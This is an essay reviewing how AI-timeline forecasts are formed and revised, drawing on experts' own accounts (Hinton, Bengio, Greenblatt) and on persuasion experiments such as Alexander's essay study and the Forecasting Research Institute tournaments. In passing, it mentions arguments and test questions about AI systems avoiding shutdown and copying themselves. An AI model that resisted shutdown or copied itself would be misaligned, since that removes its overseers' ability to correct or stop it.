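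Anyone who decides to defer still has to choose an expert. *AI Timelines* is a 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, each of whom had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote were 4, 13 and 40 years. A newcomer's forecast could therefore depend almost entirely on which of the three they trusted. The 2026 post's writer had half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around the result.

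The author eventually decided that this was a mistake, partly because someone who copies a date without its reasons can't tell when to change it. When Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, for example, a reader who remembered only the first date would have had no reason to revise it until they heard the second. Many such readers would keep repeating an outdated forecast after the forecaster had dropped it.

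Clarke proposes that people say where their dates come from. For example, someone might say that they put their own numbers into the biological anchors model after half an hour's thought and haven't decided whether they accept its assumptions. Forum users also distinguish an "independent impression", the view a person would hold if they ignored what others believe, from an "all-things-considered" view, which takes others' opinions into account. An independent impression can still include arguments from other people that the person found persuasive. If people publish their independent impressions, readers can combine their forecasts with less double counting.

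In another 2026 discussion, a forecaster who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years said this was close to their view before deferring to others. They published it in that form to avoid a cascade of people deferring to one another. After deferring, their median was somewhat later and their range wider. But they found the two views hard to separate because they had formed both while talking to many other people.

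A commenter on Clarke's essay argued that technical reasons often hide deference. When a respected researcher gives reasons for a forecast, listeners may think they are judging those reasons on their merits, even though they would have rejected the same reasons from a stranger. They also hear only the reasons the researcher chose to mention. People can make this mistake about themselves, so their accounts of why they changed their minds may be inaccurate.

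### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less (University of Toronto, *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*). Fortune quoted him in May 2023 as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and now thought this was very close.

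OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two statements, but Hinton had already shortened his forecast when CBS recorded its interview on 1 March (Lifeboat Foundation, 2023), about two weeks before the release. He worked at Google at the time, so he may have seen systems that the public had not.

Hinton also gave an argument in a talk that May, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long thought computer models were weaker than the brain, but language models had far fewer connections than a brain and, by his estimate, held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Many copies of a model can also run at once and share what each one learns, while people can only teach each other slowly. Robin Hanson had already built his 2008 case for brain emulation on the advantages of copying. Hinton apparently began to take such advantages seriously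 only when he saw how much knowledge existing models held.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio recalls reviewing a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument and became more aware of the risk, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so the danger seemed distant.

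When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main gap, although its basic design had probably not changed. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might fill that gap. He concluded with 90% confidence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

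Texts and talks influenced Bengio again after that. He credits a talk by Hinton in May 2023 with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. He also began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Russell's argument had been available to him for years, but it affected his priorities only after new systems had changed his forecast. Bart Selman had described the same order of events for the field as a whole.

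In TIME, Bengio said that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". The magazine reported the same range for both men, 5 to 20 years. Their agreement is stronger evidence than if one had copied the other, but they were not fully independent, because they had worked in the same branch of AI for decades and were reacting to the same few systems. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.3 independent opinions. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and saw the same public systems, remained unconvinced of the danger.

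In April 2025 Hinton estimated 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044, which is slightly later than the 2028 to 2043 implied by his 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years. PPC Land (2025) described the new estimate as a significant acceleration, and it does sound like one compared with "20 years or less". Hinton did sound more urgent when he said there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years, citing the arrival of AI agents, which can act in the world as well as answer questions.

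### Greenblatt's two reversals

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives more precise reasons than Hinton or Bengio. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

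He had thought it plausible that 2025 would bring a large jump, with AI completing eight-hour software tasks half of the time by August. Companies had trained much bigger models and greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. His new forecast rested on the following steps:

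- He expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which meant that AI would need four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time.
- To get there by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance.
- Even then, he expected more than another year to pass before AI could automate research engineering, and a further three to eighteen months before it could automate the rest of AI research.

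He also listed his main disagreements with Kokotajlo, so readers can see why he didn't adopt Kokotajlo's view. For example, he gave a 10% to 15% chance that the doublings would become much faster before AI could do month-long tasks reliably, while he thought Kokotajlo gave about 35%.

The title of Greenblatt's post on the Redwood Research blog suggests that GPT-5 changed his mind, and one reader asked whether he was giving too much weight to a single model. Greenblatt replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". He had used the release as an occasion to write up what he had learned over the year. Without that question, anyone collecting such accounts would probably have attributed his update to GPT-5.

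Eight months later he changed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the chance at slightly under 30% by the end of 2028. Part of the rise from 15% came from a weaker definition, and he gave perhaps 26% for full automation in the old sense. Several new models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He had also built software to direct teams of AI agents, which completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on large programming projects. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check, but the factor seemed to be around twenty. He warned that his numbers were unstable and that he had moved towards later dates in the previous week just by thinking about them more.

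*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a similar change of mind by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. In October 2025, he called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Wiblin adds that a series of interviews by Dwarkesh Patel dominated opinion in the industry in the autumn of 2025. The interviews suggested that AI could not do significant jobs without a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, no such advance had happened when the new agents proved useful in December. The interviews had apparently made many people more pessimistic, and direct experience with the agents then outweighed the interviews. But Wiblin also thinks that moods about AI have swung somewhat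 independently of technical progress since 2021. Tens of thousands of programmers praised the agents that December, many after using them, but some must also have been influenced by one another's enthusiasm.

### How far to trust these accounts

Some people credit a text, as Shane Legg credits Kurzweil's book and Karnofsky credits Cotra's report, but neither text is likely to have changed its reader's forecast date much. In these accounts, the large, sudden changes in forecast dates follow new systems or measurements of those systems. Texts seem to have had more influence on what people thought would happen after human-level AI, and on whether they worried about it.

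Memory is a weak basis for such a conclusion. In his essay, Bengio recalled thinking that human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. He told WNYC Studios that most AI researchers had expected it in perhaps 50 years. The two statements are compatible, but the second makes the change look much smaller. Statements from the time are better evidence. In 2023, when Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause, Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quoted him as saying that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, because progress had unexpectedly accelerated. That supports his later account of why he changed his mind, though it gives no date for human-level AI.

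A scientist can say without embarrassment that a new system was surprisingly good, but may be less willing, or less able, to say that a friend's alarm influenced them. Even people who use a system themselves may still have been influenced by others, since colleagues and commentators help decide which abilities seem impressive. The published accounts also come almost entirely from people who changed their minds, since someone who read Cotra's report or tried GPT-4 and kept the same date had much less reason to write about it.

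## Experiments on whether arguments change forecasts

Researchers can avoid the bias in first-person accounts by choosing in advance whom to persuade, then counting the people who keep their views as well as those who change them. Since 2016, six studies have done roughly this with arguments or forecasts about advanced AI. People who read a single essay became slightly more worried, while experts and superforecasters who argued for months hardly changed their views. Most of the studies measured worry or estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether arguments change forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

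### An essay without its author's name

In 2016 Scott Alexander was drafting an essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether it would persuade people better than existing essays. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he asked readers to read an essay and answer questions about it, and particularly encouraged those who thought the subject was stupid to join. More than 3,000 people took part.

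The last digit of each reader's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI could become dangerous: an article from the blog Wait But Why, Alexander's draft, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth was a placebo, an article by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed anything that identified the authors. Only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay, so the authors' reputations probably had little influence. About 92% read at least half of the essay.

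Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* gives the average answers, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within a year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
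| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Overall concern about AI risk, which Alexander had chosen beforehand as his main measure, rose by about half a point. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained, and all four essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

Readers' expectations about the date of human-level AI barely changed. If an answer of 5.7 means a 57% chance by 2100, and the chance is the same every year, the median date is about 2085. A rise to 59% moves it to about 2081. Belief in a takeoff lasting less than a year rose by twice as much, although Alexander did not test whether the two changes really differed. This fits the first-person accounts, in which texts seemed to influence people's views about what would follow human-level AI more than their views about when it would arrive.

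The four essays emphasised different steps of the argument, but Alexander found little evidence that any essay was more persuasive than the others on a particular step. He suggested that readers who became more worried in general might have raised all their answers. If so, they were not judging the argument one premise at a time.

The readers were also unusual in that most already liked Alexander's writing, and 60% said they knew the debate about AI risk at least fairly well. Only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who answered the first questionnaire answered the second. If those who disliked the subject were more likely to drop out, the effect after a month would look larger than it was. This would not affect the immediate rise, which Alexander measured in a single session.

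### Conversations with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 people for 40 to 60 minutes each, hoping to interest more researchers in AI safety. Gates chose 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates asked when they expected AGI, without defining it precisely, and presented two arguments similar to Stuart Russell's. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

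At some point in the conversation, 75% said that AGI would arrive eventually. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date. Two of the dates were within 50 years, three were 50 to 200 years away, and four were more than 200 years away. In the four of these interviews that were checked, the date came later in the conversation, which suggests that these people had revised their view. But someone who moves from "never" to "in more than 200 years" has little reason to do anything differently.

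Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and received 82 replies. About 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. They replied before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its release could not have influenced their answers.

These percentages don't show whether researchers changed their forecasts, because Gates did not ask for a new date. A researcher could truthfully report a "lasting effect" after learning a new term, or after concluding that people worried about AI had no case. Gates also had no control group of researchers interviewed about something else. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated.

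Gates presented the arguments in person and could respond to objections. Readers of a written forecast don't get responses to theirs, so the interviews are weak evidence about how reading one would affect their views.

### Four months of paid debate

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the group sizes the other way round. But 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished all four stages, which matches the reported dropout rates of 19% and 51% only if there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.)

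Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, and discussed them in teams. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. The second bonus was meant to reward careful thinking about forecasts that nobody could check for decades.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, this was true even of the most active participants. At the end of the experiment, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

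Disagreement about timelines explains only part of this gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that most people in both groups expected AGI by 2100. In a later survey, the institute asked superforecasters to assume AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' figure. The groups did disagree about earlier dates. The superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, and the experts gave it 9%. The superforecasters expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test in 2060, and the experts expected this in 2045.

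Karger and colleagues think the lack of change in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that supports their existing view, particularly on questions where they won't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

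Some participants blamed the format instead. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman level. Many superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey referred this person to the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, which made the problem look solvable.

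Another participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details of their own forecast. Most of their teammates used anonymous usernames. The four months may have included less real argument than one of Gates's interviews.

The experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how machine learning researchers respond to arguments.

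At least one outsider, Alexander, did change his forecast when he learned what the two groups thought, lowering his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He was unimpressed by the sceptics' arguments, at least as McCluskey described them, so he was deferring to the participants' expertise and records.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

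| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters underestimated progress by more than the experts did. Based on the Olympiad result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by 8.6/2.3, or almost four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to one, but this is far too high because faster progress in general would make all four more likely. The superforecasters would have done better on these questions if the experts had persuaded them.

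Across all the resolved questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts' errors were larger. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The superforecasters had apparently expected slower change than the experts did in both green technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

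The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and views on long-term risk. A newcomer therefore cannot yet use the results to decide which group to trust about extinction.

### Eight weeks between sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by other members of the effective altruism community.

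The participants read background material and debated online and by video call over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group accounted for nearly all the movement in percentage points, though both groups' forecasts changed by about a fifth of their starting values. The concerned group's odds of a catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments they had heard. Some movement towards the middle would be likely without any debate, because the institute had picked people with strongly opposed views, and extreme answers tend to be less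 extreme when people are asked again.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

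The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. They differed on how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups' estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

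The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two sides. Near-term economic effects, a common subject in public arguments about AI, seemed to matter little to either side's view of the risk.

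Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to this may be reasonable, since a respected colleague's change of mind is evidence, but it also means that each person may be waiting for the others to change their minds first.

### A date in a survey question

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a forecast influences people. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The text gave the year as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their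 own job and other people's, and answered questions about their worries and the policies they supported.

The main result of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) is that shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. Reading any of the three forecasts slightly increased concern about unemployment from technology, compared with reading none. The forecasts did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, and they did not meaningfully change respondents' estimates of when job losses would happen.

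When each forecast was tested separately, only the one for 2060 raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim about the next two years. That is possible, but the 2060 group's result could reach statistical significance while the other groups' fell just short, even if the groups didn't really differ. It is safer to conclude that the year made little difference.

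Respondents who had just read 2026 did not give much earlier dates than those who had read 2060, which counts against the idea that people start from any number they read and adjust it slightly. But the respondents were members of the public answering a question about their own jobs, which they know well. The forecast they read also came from unnamed experts, and Menon and Zhang did not test how much its credibility mattered.

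People's estimates can be much less stable when the subject is further from their experience. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. This difference was far larger than the effect of any argument in these studies, though the examples of unlikely events in the odds version may have caused part of it.

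### Why readers moved and debaters did not

The contrast comes partly from how the studies measured movement. Half a point is about 6% of Alexander's scale, and the concerned group's move from 25% to 20% is 5% of a probability scale. Alexander could describe his result as a modest success because he had thousands of readers and a placebo group. In a group of 11, a similar change in the median may come from one person changing their answer. It is harder to explain in this way why the sceptics stayed close to 0.1% after a median of 80 hours of work.

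The debaters may have heard the arguments before. If that explains the difference, people new to the subject should move more. Alexander found that readers who knew only a little about AI risk became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for all readers, and thought the difference too small to mean much. But the 0.5 average includes these readers, who made up 38% of the sample. If both figures come from the same people, everyone else moved by only about 0.3 points, less than half as far. Gates also had the impression that researchers who had never thought about AGI timelines revised them more readily.

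Prior exposure does not explain why the superforecasters kept their forecasts, though. Alexander thought that many people in the tournament had not really encountered arguments about extinction from AI before, and they still did not change their forecasts. He doubted that they could absorb the arguments in a couple of months while discussing many other questions. The 2023 project gave its sceptics much more time on a single subject, but the result was almost the same.

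Readers and interviewees may also have wanted to please the person asking. Alexander's readers liked him, and anyone who got an essay on AI risk could guess which answer he hoped for. The placebo group does not control for this, because its essay gave readers nothing to agree with. Alexander had worried that people would remember their first answers and deliberately raise them, so he asked only half of them for their views beforehand. The two halves gave similar answers after reading, which makes it less likely that people did this. One commenter pointed out that people might still express more agreement just because someone was trying to convince them.

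The pattern of answers is slight evidence against this explanation. Readers who wanted to please Alexander would presumably have raised all their answers, but the answer about superintelligence within thirty years stayed at 7.3. The problem is more serious for Gates's interviews, because researchers were telling the interviewer whether the interview had mattered. In the debates, the pressure was probably against changing forecasts. One participant in the tournament suspected that strong team identities had made people more stubborn.

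The debaters' different base rates are a better explanation. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other animals, such as the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent species arrived. The same proportional change in odds shifts people's probabilities by very different amounts, depending on where they started. The table shows what happens when an argument doubles the odds.

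| Probability before | Probability after | Further factor needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 125 |
| 1% | 2% | about 12 |
| 10% | 18% | about 1.1 |
| 50% | 67% | – |

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% needs about eight such independent arguments to reach 20%. Most of Alexander's readers started near the middle of his scale, where an argument of the same strength visibly changes the forecast. This explanation also fits the superforecasters' record, since they expected less change than the experts in both AI and green technology.

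But base rates cannot be the whole explanation. The sceptics' odds rose by only a fifth, so they can't have found the arguments even moderately strong. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The concerned participants moved only from 25% to 20%, although good counterarguments should have had a large effect on a forecast of 25%. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports their own side, which could apply to both groups.

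### The experiment that nobody has run

No published study appears to have measured how a dated forecast affects the timelines of working machine learning researchers. Gates talked to such researchers, but about the dangers of AI, and had no control group. Menon and Zhang showed dated forecasts to members of the general public. The tournament's participants exchanged dated forecasts, but few of them seem to have worked in machine learning.

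The experiment in Field's survey comes closest to testing whether arguments change researchers' forecasts. It tested researchers, and its readings included Leopold Aschenbrenner's near-future scenario. Field measured agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" but did not ask participants which year they expected AGI to arrive before and after the reading.

The sample, about 22 people for each text, was also too small to reliably detect an effect as large as the one on Alexander's readers. Such an effect would be about 0.2 points on Field's five-point scale. Individual answers typically varied by about 1.2 points, so the average answers of two groups of 22 would often differ by about 0.4 points by chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more precise, but probably not precise enough. Field's result therefore rules out only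 a dramatic effect on researchers.

Some written comments suggest how researchers might respond to an extrapolated date. One respondent, apparently describing Aschenbrenner's piece, compared its reasoning to Kurzweil's use of Moore's law to predict human-level intelligence. Another complained that the authors "extrapolate naively" from a graph, and that trends cannot predict the future. These readers rejected the method itself, so a more careful extrapolation would probably not have persuaded them either.

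A large survey could separate the effects of a forecast's argument, its date and its author's reputation, which none of the existing studies can do. It would be fairly cheap, because Katja Grace's team already gives different versions of its questions to randomly chosen respondents. Before asking for a date, the team could show one group a forecast with its reasoning, another only the year, and a third the year with a well-known researcher's name attached. It could then compare their answers with those of a group that saw nothing.
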